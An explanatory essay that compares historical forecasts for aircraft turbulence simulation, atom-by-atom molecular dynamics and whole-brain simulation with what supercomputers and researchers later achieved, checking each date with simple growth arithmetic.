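Direct numerical simulation calculates every eddy and needs no turbulence model. Large-eddy simulation calculates the larger eddies and models the smallest. Solving the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations takes the least computation. These equations describe only the average flow, so a model has to account for all the turbulence.

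Methods that need less computing work well for an airliner at cruising speed. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016) report in *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry* that Boeing designs its wings for cruise by computer and tests very few of them in wind tunnels. (CFD is computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of flowing air and liquids.) Landing is much harder to simulate because the flaps are out, the wing meets the air at a steep angle, and the flow separates from the surface in places. RANS is least reliable in these conditions, so engineers would like to use large-eddy simulation instead.

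Direct simulation would be better still, but its cost rises steeply with speed and size. Both enter into the Reynolds number, which indicates how turbulent a flow will be:

Reynolds number = speed × length ÷ viscosity

Viscosity here means the air's resistance to flowing, divided by its density. The higher the Reynolds number, the smaller the smallest eddies are compared with the object. If it doubles, a direct simulation needs about 1.68 times as many grid points in each of three directions and 1.68 times as many time steps, which together make eight times the work. Lecture slides by the aerodynamicist Deck give the same rule, that computing time grows as the cube of the Reynolds number.

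A golf ball in flight has a Reynolds number of about 100,000, and an airliner's wing has one in the tens of millions, so by this rule the wing needs at least a million times as much computation. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan describe a direct simulation, from about 2010, of a golf ball that wasn't spinning. It used roughly a billion grid points and agreed reasonably well with measurements, which themselves varied by 20 per cent. A tennis ball still couldn't be simulated this way, because no grid could resolve its fuzz.

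Much of the computation in simulating a wing goes into the boundary layer, the thin layer of air that the surface slows down. Near the front edge of the wing, this layer may be only a millimetre thick, and its eddies get smaller towards the surface. In *The prospect of using LES and DES in engineering design*, Larsson and Wang (2014) estimate that a large-eddy simulation that also calculates these eddies can use a grid only about four times coarser in each direction than a direct simulation. This reduces the computation by a factor of about 100, which they call "hardly a game-changer".

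The alternative is wall modelling, which uses a formula for roughly the innermost tenth of the boundary layer. Larsson and Wang cite an estimate from the 1990s that a wall-modelled simulation of a complete wing in flight would need about 10^11 grid points. This is at least five orders of magnitude fewer than large-eddy simulation would need without the formula. If computing power doubles every two years, a reduction of that size brings the date forward by 33 years.

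### The dates for a whole aircraft

Dean Chapman of NASA's Ames Research Center gave one of the earliest estimates in a 1979 lecture. According to Imlay's *Why One Trillion Cells?*, Chapman forecast rapid growth in computing power through the 1990s and estimated that a large-eddy simulation of a complete large aircraft would need a grid of a trillion points. Imlay, who writes for a company that makes software for displaying simulations, added a date. NASA planned to display a simulation with 10 billion points on demand in 2020 and one with 100 billion in 2025. Imlay extended the sequence to a trillion points in 2030 and expected the first large-eddy simulation of a full aircraft then.

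Philippe Spalart, a turbulence specialist at Boeing, made more detailed forecasts. In *Strategies for turbulence modelling and simulations* (Spalart, 2000), he estimated the grid that each method would need for a complete aerodynamic calculation, then used the growth of computing power to estimate when each would be feasible. He expected pure large-eddy simulation to be infeasible for several decades, and engineers to use RANS or a hybrid in the meantime. One hybrid, detached-eddy simulation, uses RANS close to the surface and large-eddy simulation further out. The table gives the figures for a Boeing wing from a talk by Spalart (2012).

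| Method | Grid points for the wing | Year in service at Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| RANS | 10^7 | 1995 |
| Detached-eddy simulation | 10^7 to 10^8 | 2010, for parts of the aircraft |
| Large-eddy simulation | 10^11 | 2045 |
| Direct numerical simulation | 10^20 | 2080 |

Spalart and Venkatakrishnan later explained that these projections relied on Moore's law, with computing power doubling every two years. At that rate, computing power would grow 185,000-fold in the 35 years between the last two dates. But the last grid in the table has a billion times as many points as the one above it, and a direct simulation would also need more time steps. In Deck's slides, the grid attributed to Spalart for 2080 is smaller, with more than 10^16 points, or about 100,000 times as many as large-eddy simulation needs. That fits the dates much better. With 10^20 points, the same growth rate would put direct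 simulation after 2100.

In 2016 Spalart and Venkatakrishnan reconsidered the dates for direct and large-eddy simulation of an aircraft, because supercomputers were improving more slowly. They estimated that the speed of the fastest machine had previously grown by a factor of 3.8 every two years. It would grow by a factor of only 1.8 every two years between Tianhe-2, the leader since 2013, and the exascale machine that the United States then planned for 2025. They were no longer confident that direct simulation would be possible in the 21st century, "or even that it will ever happen". They saw no reason to expect large-eddy simulation before 2045, and even that date depended on wall modelling and "a few other generous assumptions".

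The slowdown they measured doesn't justify such a large change by itself. Growth by a factor of 1.8 every two years is only slightly slower than the doubling used for the original dates. Using it from 2016 onwards would move 2045 to about 2050 and 2080 to about 2092. They were pessimistic mostly because they doubted that growth would continue at all, since they thought Moore's law was weakening and couldn't see what would replace it. They wrote that direct simulation needed another "20 or so orders of magnitude" of computing power, but doubling every two years until 2080 would supply fewer than ten. Growth by a factor of 3.8 would supply close to 20.

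They were also slightly too pessimistic about the machine, since Frontier passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022 rather than 2025. From Tianhe-2 to Frontier, the record grew by a factor of about 2.2 every two years, a little faster than the original forecasts required. Spalart's dates for aircraft simulation would still be on schedule if they depended only on the fastest computer.

### Why large-eddy simulation came early

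The 10^11 grid points in Spalart's table come from a calculation that Spalart and Venkatakrishnan set out in detail. They imagine filling the boundary layer with cubes, each as wide as the layer is thick at that place. Both wings of an airliner take about four million cubes. If each cube needs 32 grid points along each side,

4 × 10^6 cubes × 32^3 points ≈ 1.3 × 10^11 points

Extending the flaps and slats for landing roughly triples the total. Most of the computation is for a narrow band along the front edge of the wing, where the layer is thinnest and the cubes are smallest. Each square centimetre there needs nearly 100,000 points. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan concluded that RANS was the only option in that band and that large-eddy simulation would spread forward from the rest of the wing as computers improved.

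Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere found they could get useful answers from a much coarser grid. *LES of practical aeronautical flows at stall conditions* (Park, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2018) reported wall-modelled simulations of a complete aircraft model near stall, the point at which a wing starts to lose lift. Each took less than 120 hours on fewer than 3,000 processor cores. In 2021 Goc, Bose and Moin reported that a simulation with more than half a billion cells took seven hours on graphics processors. That grid has about 2,000 times fewer cells than Chapman's and 200 times fewer than Spalart's estimate for a wing.

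These simulations reproduced a Japanese wind-tunnel model of an airliner with its flaps and slats extended. Near maximum lift, they matched the measured lift almost as closely as repeated wind-tunnel tests matched one another. A simulation with 32 million grid cells used about 40,000 hours of processor time, compared with about 60,000 for a typical RANS calculation of the same aircraft. A finer version needed six times as much computing as RANS but could finish within a day on 96 graphics processors. Large-eddy simulation was therefore already close to practical, more than 20 years before Spalart expected it to be in use.

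The saving was possible because lift and drag don't depend on every eddy. The coarser grids had about 10 cells across the boundary layer at the back of the wing, whereas Spalart and Venkatakrishnan had assumed 32 throughout. This difference alone reduces the number of points in each cube about 33-fold. Towards the front, the layer was thinner but the cells did not shrink to match, so the simulations avoided most of the computation in the computationally demanding band. Predicting noise or pressure fluctuations on the surface would require a finer grid.

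It is less clear how far the result applies to real flights. The wind-tunnel model had a Reynolds number of about two million, and an airliner's is at least ten times higher. With wall modelling, the number of grid cells grows in proportion to the Reynolds number and the amount of computation grows slightly faster, so a tenfold increase requires about 20 times as much computation. The grid would grow from half a billion cells to about five billion, which is still far below 10^11, and a large machine could run the simulation. But the wind-tunnel comparison could not show whether such a coarse grid would be as accurate in flight.

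At shallow angles the real flow separated from the flaps. The coarser simulations reproduced this, but the finest one did not, and its lift was too high. Since refining the grid made this result worse, some of the agreement on the coarser grids may be luck.

Even so, this result was much better than a leading expert had expected two years earlier. In the talk *Turbulence Prediction in Aerospace CFD*, Spalart and Strelets (2019) called such simulations promising but "far from industry practical", and thought the simulations needed many exaFLOP/s. They expected detached-eddy simulation to deliver results first. The 96 graphics processors had a combined peak of less than one petaFLOP/s, though the problem they simulated was smaller than an airliner in flight.

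Industry has since taken an interest. By 2024 Konrad Goc, who had worked on the Stanford simulations, was at Boeing. *Studies of Transonic Aircraft Flows and Prediction of Initial Buffet Onset* (Goc, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used wall-modelled large-eddy simulation to study a NASA airliner model at close to the speed of sound. One aim was to predict when buffet, a shaking caused by unsteady airflow over the wing, would begin.

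How accurate the forecasts were depends on what counts as success. The first large-eddy simulation of a full aircraft came about a decade before Imlay's date of 2030. Spalart's date of 2045 was for routine service and could still be about right, because a manufacturer needs much more than one successful run before it trusts a method. Simulations reached Chapman's trillion grid points before anyone needed that many for an aircraft. By 2020 researchers had simulated turbulence on 6.3 trillion points, but in an idealised flow with no aircraft.

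The computation required for direct simulation of an aircraft has not fallen in the same way, because direct simulation must by definition calculate every eddy and so cannot use a wall model. ALCF's project page *Large-Eddy Simulation of a Commercial Transport Aircraft Model* described even calculating the eddies near the surface as infeasible on the supercomputers of the following decade.

### NASA's schedule for 2030

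NASA's *CFD Vision 2030* study, published in 2014, set dates for many advances. Spalart and Strelets list the main ones: by 2020, a hybrid simulation of an aircraft with its flaps out, at the Reynolds number of real flight; by 2021, a large-eddy simulation of the same case; by 2023, a demonstration of an efficient simulation on an exascale machine; and by 2030, a simulation at 30 exaFLOP/s of a manoeuvring aircraft, including the combustion in its engines.

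Some readers of the same chart put the large-eddy demonstration in the late 2020s, which would make the Stanford simulations several years early, although they were at wind-tunnel scale. Spalart and Strelets put it in 2021, the year the simulations appeared, but the simulations did not meet the condition about real flight.

The first deadlines for demonstrations fell in 2020. Cary, Chawner and colleagues (2021) reviewed progress for the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics in *The CFD Vision 2030 Roadmap* and found many areas behind schedule, including the hybrid simulation. At an international workshop in 2017, only one team had tried a hybrid method, and its results were "positive, but not exceptional". The reviewers also found that engineers still couldn't reliably predict where smooth airflow would turn turbulent, a milestone the study had set for 2017. They thought that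 date had been "far too early".

They were more optimistic about the 30-exaFLOP/s target. They measured computers by the memory-heavy HPCG test instead of LINPACK because they thought HPCG was a better guide to how real engineering programs would run. The target was about three orders of magnitude above Fugaku's HPCG speed, the record in 2020, and they called such a rise by 2030 "remarkably consistent" with the previous 25 years.

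The record has hardly moved since, so it would have to rise nearly 1,400-fold in about four years to meet the date. On LINPACK the gap is only about 14-fold, and the fastest machine would close it in early 2033 at the average growth rate since 2008. Engineers will probably miss the date by either measure, though by very different amounts.

Computer speed had less to do with the delays in methods. Cary and colleagues report that developers had to rewrite software for graphics processors, and that aerospace teams struggled to get time on the largest machines. To qualify for one of the main US programmes for allocating computer time, a team generally had to show that its software could use a fifth of the machine. On Summit, that was equivalent to about a million ordinary processor cores, and very little aircraft software could use that many.

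One reason is that a simulation has to calculate its time steps in order. Larsson and Wang give the example of a wing section 10 metres from front to back. The boundary layer near its front edge needs cells 0.05 millimetres thick, which limits each step to about 0.2 microseconds. Simulating the air passing the wing once takes half a million steps, and the air has to pass many times before the results settle. Adding processors lets each step cover more cells, but the steps still have to run one after another. This problem is much worse in molecular biology.

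### Simulating molecules atom by atom

Molecular dynamics works like the N-body simulations of the universe, but each particle is a single atom with a mass and usually an electric charge. Instead of gravity, the program calculates the forces on each atom from its chemical bonds and from other atoms, both near and far.

The simulation's time steps have to be short enough to follow the fastest motion in the molecule. A hydrogen atom bonded to a heavier atom vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^−15 seconds), so the program needs steps of about one femtosecond. Holding these bonds at a fixed length usually allows steps of two femtoseconds. But many proteins take microseconds, milliseconds or longer to fold or change shape, and simulating one millisecond takes 5 × 10^11 steps of that length.

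A simulation therefore has two measures of size, the number of atoms and the length of time it covers. The time needed on the computer is

running time = (simulated time ÷ time step) × computer time per step

Suppose a machine with 1,000 processors simulates a million atoms and takes a millisecond to compute each two-femtosecond step. A simulated microsecond requires 500 million steps, which take just under six days. A machine with 10,000 times as many processors could simulate up to 10 billion atoms for a microsecond in about the same time, because each processor would still handle 1,000 atoms.

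The same machine could not simulate the original million atoms for 10 milliseconds in six days. The amount of arithmetic would be the same, but there would be ten processors for every atom. Long before reaching that ratio, the processors would spend most of their time waiting for messages from one another. Cary and colleagues warn of the same difficulty for aircraft, since new processors calculate much faster but messages between them take about as long as before. One of the Stanford aircraft simulations, with 157 million cells, would have run efficiently on no more than about 160 graphics processors.

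Record simulations show this trade-off. In 2010 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, published a simulation of a small protein in water that covered just over a millisecond. It had about 18,000 atoms and ran on Anton, a machine they had designed solely for molecular dynamics. In 2017 a team at the University of Illinois published a simulation of the shell around HIV's genetic material, with 64 million atoms, that covered 1.2 microseconds. Multiplying atoms by simulated seconds gives about 18 for the protein and 77 for the virus shell. These products differ by a factor of only about four, although the shell simulation had over 3,000 times as many atoms and the protein simulation covered over 800 times as much time.

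### A forecast from 2014

In a blog post, *Predicting the Future of Simulations* (2014), a molecular modeller fitted separate trends to the two measures. Simulated time had doubled every 14 months and the number of atoms every 26. The post gave five dates for simulations that would include every atom:

| Year | Simulation |
|---|---|
| 2023 | A ribosome for 10 milliseconds |
| 2038 | A virus for 1 second |
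| 2131 | A cell for 1 hour |
| 2191 | A heart for one heartbeat |
| 2227 | A human brain, at the speed of a real one |

A ribosome builds proteins in a cell. A bacterial ribosome and the water around it contain two to three million atoms. Nobody appears to have simulated one for 10 milliseconds by 2023, and published simulations of ribosomes in full atomic detail have typically covered microseconds of simulated time.

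The forecast for the number of atoms was close. Starting from the virus shell that the Illinois group first simulated in 2013, doubling every 26 months gives about 800 million atoms for 2021. By then researchers had simulated at least two systems of about a billion atoms, one of them a coronavirus in a droplet. The forecast for simulated time was much too high. The post started from a protein simulated for a millisecond, and doubling every 14 months would have brought the record to about 0.2 seconds by 2023, but the longest published simulations still covered only milliseconds.

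The forecast failed partly because of its starting point. The millisecond simulation ran on a special-purpose computer that put one laboratory well ahead of everyone else. As with the Millennium Simulation, extending the trend from such a record assumes that the lead will last. The laboratory did build faster machines, including Anton 3, which its designers said in 2021 could simulate a million atoms for over 100 microseconds a day. At that speed, 10 milliseconds would take up to 100 days, and a ribosome might take two or three times as long because it has more atoms. The post's first milestone was therefore probably feasible by 2023, but only on one very unusual computer, and only if its owner was willing to use it for most of a year.

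Combining the two trends was a bigger mistake. The simulations with the most atoms and those with the longest simulated times were different runs on different machines. If a single series of runs had followed both trends, the number of atoms multiplied by the simulated seconds would have doubled every nine months. The speed of the fastest supercomputer has never doubled that fast for long, and since 2008 it has doubled about every 20 months. Better programs could have made up some of the difference, but the post gave no reason to expect that.

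The post also says that the number of atoms simulated rose about 10,000-fold in the 30 years since 1990, when only 24 years had passed. Over 24 years, that rise means a doubling every 22 months instead of about every 27. If the number of atoms accounts for most of the wait, the faster rate would make the dates in the 2100s and 2200s decades earlier.

For the distant targets, the time steps matter more than either growth rate. An hour in the life of a cell takes 1.8 × 10^18 steps of two femtoseconds. To finish in a year, the computer would have to complete each step in about 17 trillionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than Anton 3 does. Light travels about five millimetres in that time. Processors that handle neighbouring parts of the cell must exchange information at every step, so they would have to sit within millimetres of one another, and they would have no time left to calculate.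 More processors wouldn't solve this. Researchers could take longer steps by grouping atoms together, but the forecast specified simulating every atom.

### Protein folding: an answer from another method

Scientists had particularly hoped that long simulations would predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it usually works only after folding into a certain shape. Experiments can reveal the shape but may take months or years. A simulation that started with the unfolded chain and followed every atom could in principle find the shape from the sequence of amino acids alone.

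In 1999 IBM announced a $100 million project to build Blue Gene, a one-petaFLOP/s computer for simulating protein folding. Two years later its researchers estimated that such a machine would need about three years to simulate 100 microseconds of folding. They were too pessimistic about the computation, since in 2010 the Anton computer simulated ten times as much of a protein's motion. In 2011 the laboratory that built Anton published simulations in which 12 small proteins folded by themselves. These proteins fold unusually fast, however, and most proteins take too long to fold for even the best machines to simulate.

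Machine learning brought the breakthrough in predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned from protein structures that experimenters had already determined and from the sequences of related proteins. In the 2020 round of a regular contest to predict structures that experimenters had found but not yet published, many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had released predicted structures for over 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of the program's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

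AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without simulating folding, so extrapolating simulated time could not have shown when it would arrive. A correct forecast of when computers could simulate a typical protein folding atom by atom would have given the wrong date for learning its shape, probably by decades. The forecast would still be useful to anyone who wants to know how the protein reaches that shape and how long it takes. AlphaFold 2 doesn't predict either, and researchers still study both with molecular dynamics.

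## How have dates for simulating a brain fared?

Supercomputers reached the usual estimates of a human brain's speed about when forecasters expected, and they have since run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. But nobody has made a model that behaves like a particular person's brain, or even a particular mouse's, although two well-known forecasts predicted that a human brain would be simulated in 2019.

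A forecast can be right about one of these achievements and wrong about the others. A computer can be fast enough without any program that makes it act like a brain, and a simulated network can have the right number of neurons but the wrong connections between them.

### Computers as fast as a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know when robots could match human abilities. He therefore asked how much computing a program would need to do the brain's job, not to copy its cells. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so

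10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec expected supercomputers to exceed that speed within a decade and home computers to reach it before 2030.

He checked the figure against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He estimated that it performed the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought this was consistent because Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no measurement of that fraction, so the check adds little support for the figure.

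This was the latest of several dates. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in 1974 he thought a computer doing 10^12 operations a second would be enough, and that an Apollo-scale project could build one in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in about 20 years, given the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he raised the requirement to 10^13 and predicted that a $10,000 computer could meet it by 2020 or 2030. A decade later he raised the requirement to 10^14 and lowered the price to $1,000.

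It looks like a date that keeps receding, but Moravec had mostly changed the question. Between 1974 and 1998 his requirement rose by two orders of magnitude and his budget fell by about six and a half. His 1974 chart showed the cost of transistors falling 100-fold per decade, or 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate the changes add

(2 + 6.5) / 0.2 = 42.5 years

This moves a date of about 1984 to about 2026, which agrees with his 1998 forecast of the 2020s.

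The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead. In 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he estimated in his 2005 book that reproducing what each region of the brain does would take 10^16 calculations a second, and that emulating its individual connections would take about 10^19.

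| Forecast | Operations a second | Computer and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer, in about 20 years | ASCI Red, June 1997 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 computer, 2020 or 2030 | Graphics chips passed it before 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Supercomputer, within about a decade | Roadrunner had ten times this speed in June 2008 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Home computer, before 2030 | Graphics cards have passed it at 16-bit precision |
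| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer, about 2020 | Tianhe-2, a supercomputer, passed it by June 2013, but no $1,000 computer has |

The supercomputer dates did well. ASCI Red even belonged to a weapons laboratory, as Moravec's condition required. Moravec's dates for cheap computers are harder to score, because he counted general-purpose instructions and a graphics card gets near its peak only on certain kinds of arithmetic. Kurzweil's date for a $1,000 computer was clearly too early. Reaching 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s takes about 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips, even with 16-bit numbers, and each chip cost tens of thousands of dollars when new. Kurzweil's higher requirement of 10^19 is still about 4.5 times LineShine's LINPACK speed.

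Moravec didn't think fast hardware would be enough by itself. In *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots with computers running 10^14 instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about 20 years after his date for the computers.

### How much detail does a model need?

Copying a brain is a different task from matching its abilities, and the computation required depends on how much of the biology the copy has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), written after a workshop in Oxford, works through the possible levels of detail. It defines whole brain emulation as scanning a particular brain and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

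They listed 11 levels of detail and estimated the speed and memory needed for eight of them. At one level, the spiking network, each neuron is a simple unit that adds up incoming electrical pulses, or spikes, and sends its own when the total is high enough. The next level divides each neuron into thousands of compartments and calculates the voltages and currents in each.

The table gives the year in which they expected $1 million to buy enough memory or speed to simulate a human brain in real time. One set of speed dates assumes that processing power per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years, as it had for ordinary computers. The other assumes tenfold growth every 3.7 years, based on a supercomputer trend.

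| What the model includes | FLOP/s | Memory | Speed, ordinary-computer trend | Speed, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | Already available | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical state of each compartment | 10^22 | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemicals of metabolism | 10^25 | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 2034 | 2093 | 2048 |
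| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2038 | 2100 | 2052 |
| Positions of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2043 | 2119 | 2063 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 |

The estimate of 10^18 operations a second for spiking neurons may be too low. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10^19. Correcting the estimate would make the forecast dates four to six years later.

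Choosing the level of detail matters much more. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought an emulation would need something between spiking neurons and the chemicals of metabolism. These requirements are seven orders of magnitude apart, so the gap between their dates is

7 × 3.7 = 26 years on the supercomputer trend

7 × 6.4 = 45 years on the ordinary-computer trend

The record LINPACK speed has grown by 0.18 orders of magnitude a year since 2008. At that rate, an uncertainty of about seven orders of magnitude in the computing a brain simulation needs shifts its date by 39 years. That is several times the wait for a spiking network, which was 11 years away on the supercomputer trend, and slightly longer than the 36-year wait for a model with metabolism. Uncertainty matters less when the wait is long. For Suto's simulation of every dark matter particle, eight orders of magnitude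 changed a wait of 346 years by only about a tenth.

Narrowing this range requires knowing whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that a simple rule can replace everything below a certain size without changing what happens above it. Studying computers can't establish this. Computers themselves have scale separation, since a program can imitate a chip's logic without following the electrons, but turbulent air doesn't, because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain lacked scale separation.

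Other estimates are even further apart. Sandberg and Bostrom collected published figures ranging from 10^12 operations a second, for a calculation based on the retina, to 10^28, for one that treats tiny structures inside neurons as computing elements. In a later report, Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker previously called Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. It put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent. Those two figures are six orders of magnitude apart, which is 33 years of growth at the rate since 2008. They also concern only the performance of tasks, so they are little guide to how much computing a faithful copy would take.

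Enough time has passed to check the roadmap's speed dates. Frontier passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022, when an exascale machine cost about $600 million. That is roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s per $1 million, close to the ordinary-computer trend, which gave 10^15 in 2023. The supercomputer trend gave 2008 for 10^15 FLOP/s per $1 million, about 14 years too early. That date was wrong from the start, because the 2008 entry cites Roadrunner as having reached the speed, but Roadrunner cost about $100 million rather than $1 million.

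For a project with $1 billion to spend, Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 19 years from the dates for ordinary computers. This puts a computer fast enough for a human-sized spiking network in 2023, within a year of Frontier. Their more cautious extrapolation therefore predicted computing speed accurately, but they could not say which row of the table would count as a brain.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, later assigned probabilities to the uncertain choices. Each run of the model randomly drew a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, dates for progress in scanning and neuroscience, and a level of detail centred on detailed electrical models. The results gave a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all. The technology that caused the delay varied between runs. When emulation arrived early, a coarse model tended to be enough,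 while late arrivals more often had to wait for powerful enough computers.

### Networks with as many neurons as a brain

IBM researchers made the best-known forecast based on network size. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reported simulations with about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. They ran on Dawn, a supercomputer with 147,456 processors, and filled nearly all of its 144 terabytes of memory. The percentage in Scientific American's headline, *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, was based on a total of 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses, which fits the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The whole brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the simulation had just over 1 per cent of them.

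The paper also predicted that by 2019 the largest supercomputer could run a human brain's basic elements in real time, according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. The forecast was close for memory. If 4.5 per cent of the network filled 144 terabytes, the whole network would need about 3,200 terabytes, and Fugaku had more than that in 2020. It was further off for speed, since the first exascale machine arrived three years after the forecast date, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that simulating a mammal-scale brain in real time strains computers even with simplified neurons.

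The milestone was reached much earlier if the simulation may run slowly. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons and 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. To save memory, he regenerated the connections whenever he needed them instead of storing them. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this method unsuitable for emulation. A random-number generator can reproduce the same made-up network each time, but the connections of a real brain have to be scanned and stored in memory.

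IBM's own group reached human scale in 2012 on Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Daily Kos' *IBM simulates 530 billion neurons with 100 trillion synapses* (2012) gives the speed as 1,542 times slower than real time, so a second of activity took about 26 minutes. Closing that gap at the average growth rate of the fastest supercomputers since 2008 would take nearly 18 years, until about 2030. The network had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but it was made of simulated cores from a chip IBM was designing, and IBM ran it to develop electronics.

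Forecasts of network size were fairly good in the following years. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* described a network of 6 billion neurons, over a third of the number in the human cortex, on Japan's K computer. It predicted that the exascale computers of the 2020s could run realistic spiking networks of the whole brain. But R&D World's *Researchers Find Algorithm for Large-Scale Brain Simulations* (2018) explained that computers 10 to 100 times faster would have added little to network size without a new algorithm that used memory better.

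The largest recent run, reported in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine. It sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, only about 1 per cent of the nodes' peak speed. Neurons send short messages to thousands of scattered targets. The average message in this simulation was 357 bytes, but the network between nodes works best with messages of several thousand bytes. Extrapolating LINPACK speed is therefore a poor way to predict when a brain simulation will become feasible.

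These runs show that a computer can hold a network the size of a human brain and pass spikes around it, but not that the network works like a brain. Feng and colleagues derived the structure of their model from magnetic resonance imaging, which shows bundles of fibres but can't resolve single synapses. Their program can also regenerate synapses, as Izhikevich's did, instead of storing them. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls such human-scale runs feasibility tests.

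### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, attacked IBM's claim to have simulated a cat-sized brain. Scientific American reports that, in an open letter to the company, he accused the team's leader of "mass deception" and called the paper a "hoax". He objected that IBM's simulated neurons were far too simple. His own Blue Brain Project was trying to reproduce the shapes and electrical behaviour of real neurons in a small piece of rat cortex.

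Markram was cautious about dates at first, telling Boston University's *Mind over matter* that the project would probably "outlive all of us". But in 2009 he said his team could build a human brain in ten years, and the BBC's *Artificial brain '10 years away'* described it as a detailed, functional artificial brain.

This was implausible at the time. Blue Brain's model had about 10,000 neurons, and a human brain has 86 billion, which is 6.9 orders of magnitude more. The model would have had to double in size about every five months for ten years. The speed of the fastest supercomputers had never grown at even half that rate for long. Better programs could have closed some of the gap, but Markram also wanted more biological detail, which would have widened it.

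In January 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project for a grant of about a billion euros, according to National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?*. The plans soon became more modest. *TechnoBrainBodies-in-Cultures* describes sharing data and connecting research groups as the project's first aim, with simulation second. *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* says one goal was the infrastructure for simulating a "draft human brain model". The project ended in 2023 without a working model of a whole human brain. It left behind EBRAINS, a shared collection of brain atlases, data and simulation software.

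### Three dates for a mouse

Claims about simulating the mouse brain vary widely. In 2009 IBM's group said it had already simulated one using 512 processors. In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a simulation of the mouse cortex that used 145,728 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer, each with 48 processor cores.

The Fugaku simulation used so much more computing because it followed the electrical behaviour of each neuron in detail. It had almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (Dueweke, 2025). The University of Electro-Communications (2025), one of the Japanese partners, says the properties of the neurons and their connections came from the Allen Institute's databases. A whole mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, according to ScienceAlert's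 *Supercomputer creates one of the most realistic virtual brains ever seen*, so even this simulation covered only about an eighth of them.

Feng and colleagues estimate its speed at 7.31 petaFLOP/s. With nine million neurons, that is about 2,900 times as much arithmetic per second per neuron as in their own human-scale run. The comparison is rough because it ignores how much brain activity each program simulated per second. Still, the ratio is not far from Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that detailed electrical models need 10,000 times as much computation as spiking neuron models.

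A model of the human brain as detailed as the Fugaku simulation would have about 3,800 times as many synapses. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK, so the model would need a computer about 770 times as fast as LineShine. At the growth rate since 2008, computers would reach that speed around 2043. This estimate assumes that the work grows in proportion to the number of synapses and that the program would run as efficiently on a larger computer.

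That is a date for the computer alone. Igarashi (2025), in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends*, made a forecast that includes the biology. By his account, nobody had simulated a whole human brain by 2024 because both computing power and measurements of the brain were insufficient. He therefore examined four trends:

1. The speed of supercomputers.
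2. The classification of neurons into types, which lets a modeller give realistic properties to cells that nobody has measured individually.
3. Connectomics, the mapping of the connections between neurons.
4. Recordings of the activity of many neurons at once, which a modeller needs to set the model's parameters and test whether it behaves correctly.

Igarashi estimated from these trends that simulating the whole mouse brain at the level of cells could be possible around 2034. He estimated around 2044 for the marmoset, a small monkey, and said the human brain would probably come later.

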